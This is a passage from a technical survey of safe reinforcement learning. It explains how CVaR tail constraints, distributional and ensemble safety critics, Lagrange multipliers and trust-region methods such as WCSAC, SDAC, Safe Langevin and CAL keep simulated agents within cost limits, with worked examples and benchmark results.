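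Keswani and colleagues bound the effect of such errors on CVaR. If δ is the root-mean-square error over all quantile levels, the error in CVaR at α is at most δ/√α. An overall error of 1 therefore allows an error of up to 3.2 at α = 0.1 and 10 at α = 0.01. The bound is reached when the entire quantile error lies in the tail and has one sign, which is plausible when the tail has the least data. The designer can't calculate the bound during training because δ depends on the unknown true distribution, so Keswani and colleagues adjust the multiplier using measured episode costs instead of the critic's CVaR.

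Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the tail from moderately bad outcomes. Its central theorem states that, for a broad class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. With both parameters fitted to the observed excesses, the formula extends the curve beyond the worst outcome seen so far.

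The extrapolation is sensitive to ξ. Suppose one episode in ten costs more than 40, and σ = 10. The CVaR at α = 0.01 is 73 if ξ is 0, 89 if ξ is 0.2 and 146 if ξ is 0.5. With only a few dozen excesses, it is hard to tell these values of ξ apart.

NS and colleagues add a Pareto tail to a reward critic. Quantiles describe the distribution up to the 0.96 level, and the Pareto formula covers the rest. In one test, a simulated running robot had a 5% chance of a penalty of 50 at each step above a speed threshold. Their agents exceeded the threshold in 2.9% of steps, compared with 17% to 41% for three methods with ordinary quantile critics, and their return was close to the best of the three. On the Walker2d robot, the failure rate was lower by a similar factor, but the return was 173, compared with 190 to 588 for the other methods. An agent that stays above the threshold for many steps will probably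 be penalized at least once, so these tests provide little evidence about accidents that happen once in a thousand episodes.

This method derives its Pareto tail from the critic's own upper quantiles rather than from recorded outcomes, so the tail can smooth and extend those quantiles but has no information about accidents missing from the replay buffer. The accompanying proof also supports a smaller reduction in variance than it appears to. For a threshold at 0.96 and a quantile at 0.99, the formulas give a 33-fold reduction, but they assume that both estimates use the same number of samples. Because only 4% of outcomes lie above the threshold, the reduction is about 1.3-fold when both use the same total amount of data. Any larger reduction depends on the true tail being close to a Pareto distribution.

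The EVO algorithm, from *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), instead fits the tail to sampled episode costs. It takes the costs above the mean, adds reweighted samples from earlier policies, fits a Pareto distribution to them, and uses it to tighten the limit on expected cost. The Pareto distribution fitted the paper's training data better than a Gaussian did. EVO stayed within a cost limit of 25 with as few as 10 samples on one navigation task, and with more than 20 on PointGoal1. The four main baselines were CPO, the Gaussian version of Yang and colleagues' algorithm, and Sauté and Simmer, which add safety information to the state. None of them has a quantile critic, so the comparison doesn't show that EVO is better than one. The Pareto fit also relies on a theorem about the far tail, and the mean is a low threshold for applying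 it. Gao and colleagues warn that the fit may be poor when extreme and normal costs are close together.

Other work applies the same theory directly to the total costs of simulated runs, without a critic. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) did this for policies with only a few parameters. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extended the approach to neural networks in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* and tested it on hedging financial risk. The resulting policies behaved much like ordinary CVaR-trained ones in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios.

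Safety costs may suit this theory less well than financial losses do. *SteinGate* (2026) points out that many episodes have a cost of exactly zero, and that the costs of others cluster at a threshold because the episode ends there or the designer caps the cost. A smooth Pareto curve fits these clusters badly. SteinGate instead compares the policy's measured costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe.

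In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (October 2026) tested whether predicting the cost distribution brings the tail within the limit. They gave SAC-Lag a 32-quantile cost critic on PointGoal1 and sampled costly steps more often during training. As they penalised cost more heavily, the return approached zero, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 stayed above about 130, against a limit of 25. They don't identify the cause. Possible causes include poor tail estimates and hazards that block the way to the goal. The critic also predicts discounted cost from a given state onwards, whereas their test measured undiscounted cost over whole episodes. On two velocity tasks, variants of their algorithm with a quantile critic and with a mean-cost critic both brought the tail within the limit.

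## How does a tail estimate steer the policy?

A distributional critic affects the agent's behaviour only when an algorithm uses its CVaR estimate to train the policy. Some algorithms turn the estimate into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, and others use it to restrict each policy update directly.

### Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, replaced expected cost with CVaR in both of the places where SAC-Lag uses it to steer the agent. (WCSAC is short for Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic.) The 2021 version has the Gaussian critic, and the extended version adds the quantile critic. WCSAC collects data and keeps slow copies of its critics as SAC-Lag does. With Γ(s, a) for the predicted CVaR at risk level α, the other steps in a round are:

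1. The algorithm updates two reward critics that started from different weights. Wherever it needs a reward estimate, it uses the lower of the two.
2. It updates the safety critic.
3. It changes the policy to reduce the average of β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + λ Γ(s, a).
4. It adjusts β to keep the policy's randomness above a set minimum, and adjusts λ to reduce the average of λ (d − Γ(s, a)). So λ rises if the average Γ is above the discounted limit d and falls if it is below.

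Taking the lower of two reward estimates counteracts the overestimation that Fujimoto and colleagues described. WCSAC has only one safety critic, so it has no such protection for cost. If that critic's estimate is too low, the error enters both the policy update and the multiplier update.

Random actions can be unsafe, so Yang and colleagues recommend setting a low minimum for the policy's randomness, or none. In the extended version of their paper, they usually give the multiplier λ a higher learning rate than the networks, because a slow multiplier does not make the policy safer quickly enough. They found that harder tasks tend to need a bigger difference between these rates, and the designer has to tune that difference for each environment.

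### One update by hand

This example uses the discounted limit of 2.5 from earlier, with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The Gaussian critic predicts a mean cost of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 across the batch. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is 2.0 + 0.80 × 1.5 = 3.2, which exceeds the limit even though the mean does not.

| Method | Number compared with 2.5 | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 2.0 | 0.95 |
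| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.07 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.21 |

SAC-Lag relaxes the penalty on the same data that makes WCSAC tighten it.

The tail estimate also changes the policy update. Suppose the agent can choose between a risky action and a steady one. The risky action has a predicted reward of 6.0 and the costs above, while the steady action has a reward of 5.5, the same mean cost and a cost standard deviation of 0.5. SAC-Lag prefers the risky action whatever the value of λ, because the mean costs are equal. At α = 0.5, WCSAC gives the risky action a CVaR of 3.2 and the steady action a CVaR of 2.4. At λ = 1, their scores are 6.0 − 3.2 = 2.8 and 5.5 − 2.4 = 3.1, so the policy shifts towards the steady action.

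At α = 1, Γ equals the expected cost, so WCSAC with a Gaussian critic becomes SAC-Lag. The variance network still trains, but nothing uses its output. With a quantile critic, α = 1 also gives an expected-cost method, but one that estimates the mean by averaging quantiles.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-step problem. At each step, the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for neither. The cost limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, but 81% of its episodes cost 2. Its CVaR at α = 0.5 is therefore 2, which breaks the limit. If the policy must use the same probability at both steps, meeting the CVaR limit lowers that probability to about 0.69 and the expected reward from 1.8 to 1.38. The policy loses this much reward to avoid exceeding the limit by only 0.05 because CVaR averages all the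 worst outcomes, including those barely over the limit.

### One weight for every state

WCSAC's definition of a safe policy requires Γ to stay within the limit at every step. The multiplier update enforces a weaker condition, because it compares the limit with the average of Γ over a batch.

Suppose half of all layouts force the agent to incur a cost of exactly 40, and the other half cost nothing. The agent can see the layout, so an accurate critic predicts 40 or 0 with no spread. Leaving discounting aside, Γ averages 20 at every α. With a limit of 25, λ falls, even though the worst half of episodes cost 40 each. In general, the average of the CVaRs from separate starting states can't exceed the CVaR over all episodes, and it can be much lower.

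Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) raise this objection in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* to explain why WCSAC's costs barely changed on four Safety Gym tasks when they lowered α from 1 to 0.25. The explanation is plausible, since Safety Gym draws a new layout for every episode and much of the variation in cost may come from the layout. They didn't test it separately.

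### The multiplier's memory

A multiplier accumulates past violations, and it can rise much faster than it falls. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the CarButton task, where the cost limit was 25, an agent trained without the limit had an average cost of 201 per episode, which is 176 over. Costs can't go below zero, so an episode can be at most 25 under the limit. With the plain update, each round at a cost of 201 therefore takes at least seven rounds at zero cost to undo. In the meantime, the agent may learn that standing still is best.

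Kim and Oh (2023) describe this failure in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, where they compare WCSAC with their own method. They write that WCSAC becomes overly conservative after heavy violations early in training. In their simulation of the Jackal, a wheeled robot, WCSAC agents froze at their starting positions. When Keswani and colleagues ran WCSAC on other tasks in 2026, its agents often moved well, so the method can cause freezing but does not always do so.

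The multiplier λ can also be slow to grow again once it has shrunk almost to zero. The extended WCSAC keeps λ positive by computing it as ln(1 + eˣ) and adjusting x. The slope of this function is 1 − e^(−λ), so the same small change in x moves λ about 63 times less at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 1. With the Gaussian critic, Yang and colleagues saw λ settle quickly at a small value on the two harder Safety Gym tasks while costs stayed over the limit. They attribute this mainly to the critic's estimate being below the limit, but the small slope may also have contributed.

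### Restricting the update instead

At each update, a trust-region method searches for the policy with the highest predicted return among those that meet the limit and stay within a small KL divergence of the current policy. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The method does not use a running weight. CPO (2017) applies it to expected cost, and Kim and Oh extended it to CVaR in *TRC* (2023), using a method they first published in 2022.

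The difficulty is predicting the CVaR of a policy that has not yet run. Kim and Oh assume that the cost-return is Gaussian, so they need only two averages: J_C, the mean of the cost-return, and J_S, the mean of its square. The variance is J_S − J_C². For a new policy π′ close to the current policy π, they predict

J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + average of [π′(a|s) / π(a|s)] A_C(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is how much more cost action a leads to in state s than the policy's average there. The ratio gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. A similar formula predicts J_S, and the Gaussian formula combines both predictions into a CVaR.

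Kim and Oh prove that the true CVaR is at most this prediction plus a term that grows with the largest difference between the two policies. Enforcing the whole bound would allow only tiny policy updates, so they drop the extra term, limit the KL divergence instead, and replace the CVaR with a linear approximation. As a result, the bound doesn't strictly apply to the algorithm they run.

Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, x, which may change by at most 0.1 per update, and raising it by 0.1 increases the return but adds 0.4 to the CVaR. If the CVaR is 2.3 and the limit is 2.5, the best update raises x by 0.05, which brings the CVaR exactly to the limit. If the CVaR is 3.2, no allowed change can bring it down to 2.5, so the algorithm lowers x by the full 0.1 regardless of the return, and the CVaR falls to 2.8. The next update can reach the limit, so it lowers x by only 0.075, with no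 penalty carried over from the earlier violation.

TRC is on-policy, but the off-policy version (also 2022) reuses data from the replay buffer. It estimates the current J_C from freshly measured costs and uses older data only to predict how a policy change would alter J_C, with a ratio that corrects for the policies that collected those data. The allowed step also shrinks as the current policy diverges from the policies that collected the data. With a trust region of 0.001, the step can be full size if the policies match, 38% of that if their KL divergence is 0.001, and 8% if it is 0.01.

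Violations rose when Kim and Oh left out the correction and treated old data as if the current policy had produced them. In six simulated tasks, the off-policy method had the best scores and the fewest violations, counting its α = 1 and α = 0.125 versions together. The score is the total reward divided by one plus the number of violations, so it heavily favors caution. The α = 0.125 version had fewer violations than the α = 1 version on three tasks, but about as many on the two with unstable robots, where staying upright was difficult.

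### Several limits at once

A legged robot may have to keep its balance, keep its body off the ground and place its feet on time, with a separate cost and limit for each. A multiplier method needs one weight per limit, and the weights interact because they all affect the same policy. With a trust-region method, there may be no policy inside the trust region that meets all the limits at the start of training. The simplest remedy is to reduce only one of the costs that exceed their limits, but that step may push another cost over its limit.

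Safe Distributional Actor-Critic (SDAC), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses all the limits to choose the recovery step. Suppose the policy has two parameters, x and y, and a step can be at most 1 long. The balance cost is 3 over its limit and rises by 1 per unit of x. The height cost is 0.2 under its limit, falls by 0.6 per unit of x and rises by 0.8 per unit of y.

Reducing the balance cost alone means lowering x by 1. The height cost then rises by 0.6, which puts it 0.4 over its limit. SDAC first reduces the demand on the balance cost from 3 to 1, the most that one step can achieve. It then finds the shortest step that meets this demand and keeps the height cost within its limit: x falls by 1 and y by 0.5. This is slightly too long, so SDAC scales it down to 0.89 and 0.45. The balance cost falls by 0.89, and the height cost rises by 0.18 and stays within its limit. (The real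 algorithm also adds a small safety margin to each limit.)

Kim and colleagues prove that recovery steps reach a policy within all the limits after finitely many updates. The proof assumes that such a policy exists, the trust region is small enough, and the costs are convex functions of the policy's parameters. Convexity rules out poor local minima where a step-by-step search could get stuck, but the costs generally aren't convex for neural network policies. The computing time for a recovery step grows with the square of the number of limits.

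In tests on three simulated legged robots with three limits each, SDAC met all the limits in 1.93 times fewer steps than the next best method. These tests used α = 1, so they show the value of the recovery step but don't measure the effect of tail estimates. On Safety Gym with a single limit and α = 0.25, SDAC had 1.78 times fewer violations than the next best method, though WCSAC earned more reward on two of the four tasks.

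SDAC has quantile critics but uses only their mean and standard deviation, which it puts into the Gaussian formula. This discards the information about the distribution's shape that makes quantile critics useful, and it can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose policy A always has a cost of 10, while policy B has a cost of 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. B's cost is never higher than A's. But B has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so at α = 0.1 the formula gives 14.3 for B and 10 for A. With a limit of 12, A would meet the constraint under this formula and B would not. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may reduce uncertainty instead of risk. They kept it because estimating CVaR with an extra variable had destabilised training in earlier experiments.

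The main drawback of the trust-region approach is that it needs a formula to predict how the constrained statistic will change with the policy. The CVaR formula used here assumes a Gaussian distribution. A multiplier can work with any estimate that the policy update can differentiate, including the CVaR of a quantile critic. However, a trust-region method doesn't carry over the effects of past constraint violations as a multiplier does, and it checks the predicted effect of each step before taking it. Each of its small steps takes more computation, and the check is only as good as the estimates behind it.

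### Other statistics to limit

CVaR is one of several measures that a designer can limit. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also allows limits on the mean, the variance or the probability of reaching a bad state, and each limit misses a different kind of danger.

A limit on the variance of the cost does not limit its mean, so a policy with a cost of 100 in every episode would satisfy it. It also penalises unusually low costs as much as unusually high ones. In practice it makes sense only alongside a limit on the mean, and the Gaussian CVaR formula in effect combines the two.

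A quantile limit, as in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is the same as a limit on a probability. Requiring the 0.8-quantile to be at most 25 means that at most 20% of episodes may cost more than 25. The ten episodes from earlier satisfy this limit, since only those costing 60 and 100 exceed it. They would still satisfy it if the 100 were a million, but the CVaR at α = 0.2, which is 80 for these episodes, would rise.

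If the cost-return is Gaussian, a limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold can be restated as a limit on CVaR. Kim and Oh use this to choose α. An agent stays below 25 violations per episode with 95% probability if its mean plus 1.645 standard deviations is at most 25, and the CVaR formula gives almost exactly this factor at α = 0.125. A designer can convert a target probability to α this way as long as the cost-return is close to Gaussian.

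Estimating the probability of ever reaching a bad state doesn't require a distributional critic, because the undiscounted expected cost equals that probability if the cost is 1 on first entering the state and 0 otherwise. Recovery RL and Conservative Safety Critics, both from 2021, use a predicted probability of failure to correct individual actions before the agent takes them. Kim and Oh point out that checking every action can slow the agent's reactions.

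### Driving the multiplier with observed costs

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (2026) goes back to the multiplier but stops using the critic to adjust it. Keswani and colleagues keep a window of recent episode costs and set

λ ← max(0, λ + η (CVaR of the costs in the window − d)).

The ten episodes from earlier have a mean of 20 and a CVaR at α = 0.5 of 39. With a limit of 25, using the mean would lower λ in proportion to 5, while using the CVaR raises it in proportion to 14. The paper proves that the CVaR signal is always at least as large as the mean signal. This follows directly from averaging only the worst episodes, and it doesn't show that the larger signal leads to a better policy.

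The policy update still uses the CVaR of the cost, estimated by a single quantile critic. To estimate reward, the algorithm uses three pairs of critics, takes the lower value in each pair, and averages the three results. During training, it adds random noise to the reward critics' weights, a technique called Langevin dynamics, to keep the critics different from one another and help them escape poor solutions. The same noise made the cost critic's quantiles unstable, so Keswani and colleagues train that critic without it.

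When λ is updated from observed costs, it keeps rising while the measured tail is over the limit, even if the critic's predictions are too low. The limit can also stay in its natural units, such as 25 per episode, with no conversion for discounting.

The penalty on each action still depends on the critic's estimate, however. If the critic predicts a CVaR of 0 for a dangerous action, raising λ leaves that action's penalty at zero. The policy will instead avoid other actions for which the critic predicts a high CVaR, whether or not they caused the accidents.

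The observed signal also arrives late. A safety critic can raise its estimate as soon as a new record enters the replay buffer, but the window of recent episodes changes only when an episode ends, and most of its contents come from older policies. If the window holds 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, a newly dangerous policy takes 20,000 steps to fill it, and a newly safe policy is still penalized for earlier policies' accidents. Because the algorithm updates λ at every step, it applies the same outdated signal 1,000 times before the next episode ends. The window can also miss rare accidents. If one episode in a hundred ends in an accident, a window of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none. Keswani and colleagues also hold λ fixed for the first 100,000 steps, which is about 100 full episodes.

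Keswani and colleagues bound the CVaR error by δ/√α, which holds because the mean squared error within the tail is at most δ²/α. One could allow for this error by lowering the limit from d to d − δ/√α. They don't, because δ is unknown and because the critic's training loss quickly became small. But the training loss compares the critic with targets built from its own predictions, so a critic whose training data contains no accidents can have a very low loss and still be badly wrong.

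They tested the method on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, α = 0.5 and five training runs per task. The table gives mean episode cost, with mean return in brackets, for their method and two of the five methods they compared it with.

| Task | SAC-Lag | WCSAC (quantile critic) | Safe Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 13.7 (1,707) | 10.6 (2,846) | 3.6 (3,104) |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 7.2 (2,777) | 0.0 (2,814) | 0.0 (2,828) |
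| Walker2d velocity | 28.2 (2,582) | 29.1 (2,705) | 5.1 (3,004) |
| Swimmer velocity | 26.9 (14.1) | 16.3 (18.2) | 2.4 (13.1) |
| Humanoid velocity | 0.3 (5,142) | 7.2 (2,995) | 0.0 (5,184) |
| Hopper velocity | 18.6 (935) | 15.4 (1,040) | 12.5 (1,293) |
| CarCircle1 | 29.3 (19.6) | 15.8 (17.0) | 8.9 (17.7) |
| CarGoal1 | 17.3 (11.9) | 6.8 (10.3) | 10.1 (22.2) |
| PointCircle1 | 29.0 (71.6) | 10.7 (36.4) | 19.2 (46.7) |
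| PointGoal1 | 20.0 (15.0) | 3.2 (5.5) | 16.9 (11.0) |

Keswani and colleagues report that Safe Langevin had the lowest cost on seven of the ten tasks, including a tie with WCSAC at zero on HalfCheetah. Only one of the seven is a navigation task. Among methods that stayed within the cost limit, Safe Langevin had the highest return on four tasks, all velocity tasks. On CarCircle1, a version of SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier had a return of 28.4 at a cost of 11.3, compared with 17.7 at 8.9 for Safe Langevin. Both costs were far below the limit, and the problem only requires staying within it, so Safe Langevin's lower cost brought no benefit.

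The method limits a CVaR, but these costs are means, so the table can't show whether the tail met the limit. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because the cost on Hopper was 12.5 ± 23.4 across training runs, which suggests that some runs were well over 25.

The results also don't show how much the observed-cost multiplier contributed. Safe Langevin and WCSAC had the same kind of safety critic and the same α here, but they differed in their reward critics as well as in the multiplier. Keswani and colleagues varied the optimisers, the number of reward critics and α, but didn't run their method with a multiplier driven by the critic. Lowering α from 1 to 0.2 reduced costs during training with little loss of return, which supports limiting the tail regardless of which signal drives λ.

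Keswani and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 collisions or other violations per episode in a driving simulator with random traffic. Safe Langevin settled at a lower violation rate than the other methods, but none of them met the limit. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. If they are right, no policy could have met the limit, and a multiplier driven by observed violations would keep rising for as long as training lasted.

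## How can a critic allow for its own ignorance?

A tail constraint helps only if the critic's predicted cost distribution reflects at least some of the danger. In the corridor example, where the critic predicted a cost of 3 instead of 40, a distributional critic's CVaR could also be about 3. Several methods therefore raise the cost estimate itself where it is likely to be uncertain.

### Turning disagreement into a margin

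For each action, Wu and colleagues combine the predictions of an ensemble of safety critics into one figure:

estimate = mean + k × standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how far the critics' predictions differ and k sets the amount of caution.

Suppose four critics predict costs of 18, 20, 22 and 24. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so adding k standard deviations to the mean gives an estimate of 22.1 at k = 0.5 and 25.5 at k = 2. If the limit is 25 and the batch average equals the estimate, the multiplier λ falls at k = 0.5 and rises at k = 2.

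A simpler rule is to take the highest prediction, here 24. With two critics this is the same as setting k = 1, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them. With more than two, the maximum tends to rise with every critic added, while the margin of k standard deviations approaches a fixed value. The maximum also depends entirely on one critic. If the 24 were 44, the maximum would rise to 44, but the estimate at k = 0.5 would rise only to 31.2. A large k removes this advantage, since at k = 2 the estimate would be 47, higher than any of the four predictions.

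Wu and colleagues describe the estimate as an approximate upper bound on the true cost with high confidence, but the level of confidence depends on k. If the true cost were normally distributed around the ensemble's mean, with the same standard deviation as the predictions, it would be below the estimate 98% of the time at k = 2 but only 69% at k = 0.5. They used k = 0.5 on every benchmark task but one. On the Hopper velocity task, k = 0.5 was still enough to put the estimate above the measured cost.

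Some of the benefit comes from averaging the critics' predictions rather than from the margin. In the earlier example of ten actions that each have a true cost of 20, the lowest estimate from a single critic averaged 12.3. Averaging four critics with independent errors raises the lowest estimate to about 16.2. Adding the margin brings the chosen action's estimate to about 18 at k = 0.5, which is still below the true cost, and to about 22 at k = 2.

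### When the critics agree and are wrong

An error that all the critics share adds nothing to their standard deviation. If all four predicted 3 for the corridor, the estimate would be 3 at any k.

The critics are likely to share errors when the data contain no accidents, as in the earlier example of 50 crossings without a collision. They may also disagree too little about places the agent has never visited. Four barely trained networks might predict −0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for a crossing whose true cost is 40. These predictions have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so the estimate at k = 2 is 0.9. The spread reflects how the networks were initialized and is unrelated to how bad an accident could be.

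Errors shared by all the critics probably explain why the margin was too small at first on PointButton2. More critics would measure the disagreement more reliably, but they wouldn't remove these errors. When Wu and colleagues varied the ensemble size, larger ensembles generally had lower costs, but the benefit was smaller on Hopper and PointButton2 than on the harder CarButton2.

### Conservative Augmented Lagrangian

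Wu and colleagues added the ensemble estimate to SAC-Lag to make Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL, 2024). CAL uses the estimate in both the policy update and the multiplier update, but leaves it out of the critics' training because a margin inside the training target would accumulate through bootstrapping, as an error does.

If the margin keeps the estimate from ever falling below the true cost, every policy that appears to meet the limit does, but some safe policies appear to break it. Suppose the critics' mean is exactly right and their standard deviation is 2.24. With k = 2 and a limit of 25, CAL accepts only policies with a true cost of up to 20.5. It rules out those between 20.5 and 25, which are safe and may earn more reward.

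Lowering k would allow some of them again. But the margin also depends on the disagreement, which is unstable during training, so the designer can't control the margin through k alone. Wu and colleagues instead try to reduce the disagreement by making training steadier.

They do this with the augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimisation technique that adds a squared penalty to the objective. With g for the estimate minus the limit d, the policy maximises

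Q_r − λg − (c/2)g²

as long as λ + cg is positive. Otherwise it maximises reward alone. Here c is a fixed positive setting, not the cost of a step. The slope of the penalty with respect to g is λ + cg, so the policy update is the same as before except that

max(0, λ − c(d − estimate))

replaces λ. The multiplier itself still changes slowly, by the usual rule. The table shows the difference for λ = 1, c = 10, a discounted limit of 2.5 and a multiplier step size of 0.1.

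| Estimated cost | λ after one ordinary update | Weight on cost in CAL's policy update |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2.45 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.6 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 1.05 | 6 |

The weight changes immediately when the estimate crosses the limit, which also reduces the problem of a multiplier that stays high after early violations. If λ is still 5 but the estimate has fallen to 2.0, CAL's weight on cost is already zero. When the estimate equals the limit, the weight is λ, so under standard assumptions the extra term doesn't change which policies are best.

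A small example shows why the squared term steadies training. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, x. The reward is x, and the cost exceeds the limit by x, so the best choice is x = 0, which requires λ = 1. In ordinary training, x rises at the rate 1 − λ, and λ rises at the rate x. If x starts above zero, λ climbs past 1 and pushes x down. But λ starts to fall only when x is below zero, and by then it is too high. As a result, x and λ circle the solution indefinitely, like a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring. The squared term adds friction by changing the rate for x to 1 − λ − cx. The swings die out fastest at c = 2. At c = 10, the friction is so strong that x returns to zero about ten times more slowly.

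Wu and colleagues prove a more general version. They define an "energy" that combines how fast the policy and λ are changing, and show that it falls steadily near a local optimum if c is large enough. The proof treats training as continuous and doesn't give a value for c. In their experiments, they set c to 10 on most tasks, 100 on Ant, and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

Steadier training should reduce caution, though the argument for this is informal. A steady policy keeps visiting similar states, so the replay buffer fills with relevant data and the critics' predictions for those states converge. The margin then shrinks, and the policy can move closer to the true limit. If the standard deviation in the example above fell from 2.24 to 0.5, the highest acceptable cost would rise from 20.5 to 24. On Hopper and PointButton2, the critics' disagreement fell towards zero during training,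 and the estimate approached the measured cost.

However, the disagreement between critics shrinks only in regions the agent visits. If the agent avoids a region because the critics' estimates differ there, it collects no new data from that region, and the disagreement may persist. The agent could then fail to find a better policy that requires crossing the region.

### CAL's benchmark results

Besides running a trial in online advertising, Wu and colleagues tested CAL on Safety Gym and velocity tasks, with six training runs per task. They compared it with three off-policy methods: SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier, WCSAC at α = 0.1, and CVPO (2022), which separates the policy update from the multiplier. They report that CAL clearly outperformed all three on every task when data was limited, but they show the results only as curves.

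They also ran five on-policy methods for 5 million steps each. CAL reached broadly similar rewards with far fewer steps. One of the five, IPO, got higher rewards on several Safety Gym tasks but did worse on the velocity tasks. None of the five met the limit on every task.

CAL had an advantage unrelated to its critics, because on most tasks it made 20 training updates per environment step, many more than the other off-policy methods made by default. Wu and colleagues gave those methods up to 20 updates per step on Hopper and PointButton2. The methods earned more reward but did not comply better with the limit. The extra updates may therefore explain some of CAL's lead in reward, but probably not its lead in safety.

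The comparison with WCSAC is harder to interpret. WCSAC's tail constraint at α = 0.1 is stricter than CAL's limit on the mean, so it should lose some reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that WCSAC may also have performed worse because its learned variance was less stable than an ensemble's. That may be true, but the two can't replace each other, because WCSAC's variance measures outcome randomness while an ensemble's measures estimation uncertainty.

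Wu and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or varying one component of CAL at a time. With k = 0, the algorithm still averaged the ensemble but added no margin. Violations rose significantly, and the final policy exceeded the limit on PointButton2 and CarButton1. Raising k generally lowered the cost, but setting it too high also limited the reward.

Setting c to 0 caused severe oscillations that hurt both reward and safety, while a very large c slowed the improvement in reward, as in the spring example. On two tasks, using the margin without the squared term led to more violations during training than the full algorithm did, even with a k much larger than CAL's 0.5, so a bigger margin evidently doesn't make up for an unstable multiplier.

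### Raising estimates for the policy's own actions

A single critic can also be cautious if its training loss rewards high estimates. Conservative Safety Critics, the 2021 method that checks actions before the agent takes them, adds this term to the usual squared error:

w × (average Q_c for recorded actions − average Q_c for the policy's actions),

where w is a positive weight. Training minimises the loss, so this term pushes up the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and pushes down those for actions in the replay buffer. The squared error pulls both back towards their targets.

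For a simple table of values, the balance between the two has an exact solution. If the policy chooses an action with probability p, the action makes up a share b of the records for that state, and the loss includes half the squared error, then

estimate = target + w(p/b − 1).

In an example with w = 1 and two possible actions, the policy chooses the first action 80% of the time, but that action makes up only 40% of the records, so its estimate rises by 1. The policy chooses the second action 20% of the time, and that action makes up 60% of the records, so its estimate falls by 0.67. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate rises by 0.67. This average can never fall below the average target, but the estimate for a single action can fall below its own target. If the first action made up only 1% of the records, its estimate would rise by 79.

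The increase depends on an action's share of the records, not on how many records it has. An action that makes up 40 of 100 records gets the same increase as one that makes up 400,000 of a million, although the critic's estimate should be far more reliable for the second. The penalty therefore changes with the policy's behaviour, whereas an ensemble's margin can also shrink as data accumulates.

The agent draws a new action if the predicted probability of failure is above a threshold. In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, the method had fewer failures during training than earlier methods, and its task performance was competitive.

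### Remembering costly states

Gao and colleagues, who measured underestimation in CPO and PID Lagrangian, proposed a correction based on places where the agent has already incurred cost. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE, 2025), stores costly states in a memory and adds an artificial cost to any state that resembles them. The artificial cost is

c_I = √(sum of ξ / (ℓ² + ξ)),

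where the sum covers the ten nearest remembered states, ℓ is the distance to each, and ξ is 0.001. To save computation, the algorithm measures distances after a random projection that compresses each state into fewer numbers.

If a state is identical to all ten of its neighbours, c_I is √10, or 3.16. At a distance of 0.1 from each it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. (The algorithm then rescales these values.) The critic's training target becomes

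y = c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′),

where β controls the size of the correction.

The algorithm adjusts β according to the critic's measured bias ε, which is its current estimate minus the true cost:

β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − ηε/c_I)).

Here η is a step size and n is the number of updates so far. If η is 0.1 and c_I is 0.5, the expression in brackets is β + 0.4 when the critic's estimate is 2 too low and β − 0.4 when it is 2 too high.

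The factor γⁿ then shrinks the result regardless of the bias. At γ = 0.99 and n = 500, the factor is 0.007. Gao and colleagues include it so that they can prove the critic converges to the correct values. The proof works because the artificial cost disappears, leaving an ordinary critic. It assumes a finite table of values with unlimited visits to every entry. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, so the correction may fade while the critic is still underestimating cost.

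A more basic difficulty is that calculating ε requires the true cost, which nobody knows. Gao and colleagues approximate it by adding up the discounted costs in episodes sampled from the current policy. This works poorly for rare accidents. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 0.5 for the earlier crossing, where the chance of a collision is 1 in 100 and the expected cost is 1. In 99 episodes out of 100 the measured cost is 0, so the critic appears to overestimate, and β falls when it should rise.

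Averaging over many episodes would solve this, but it takes a lot of fresh data, and a designer with such accurate measurements could train the critic on them directly. Because the method needs fresh episodes, it is also better suited to on-policy algorithms. Both versions of MICE build on such algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian.

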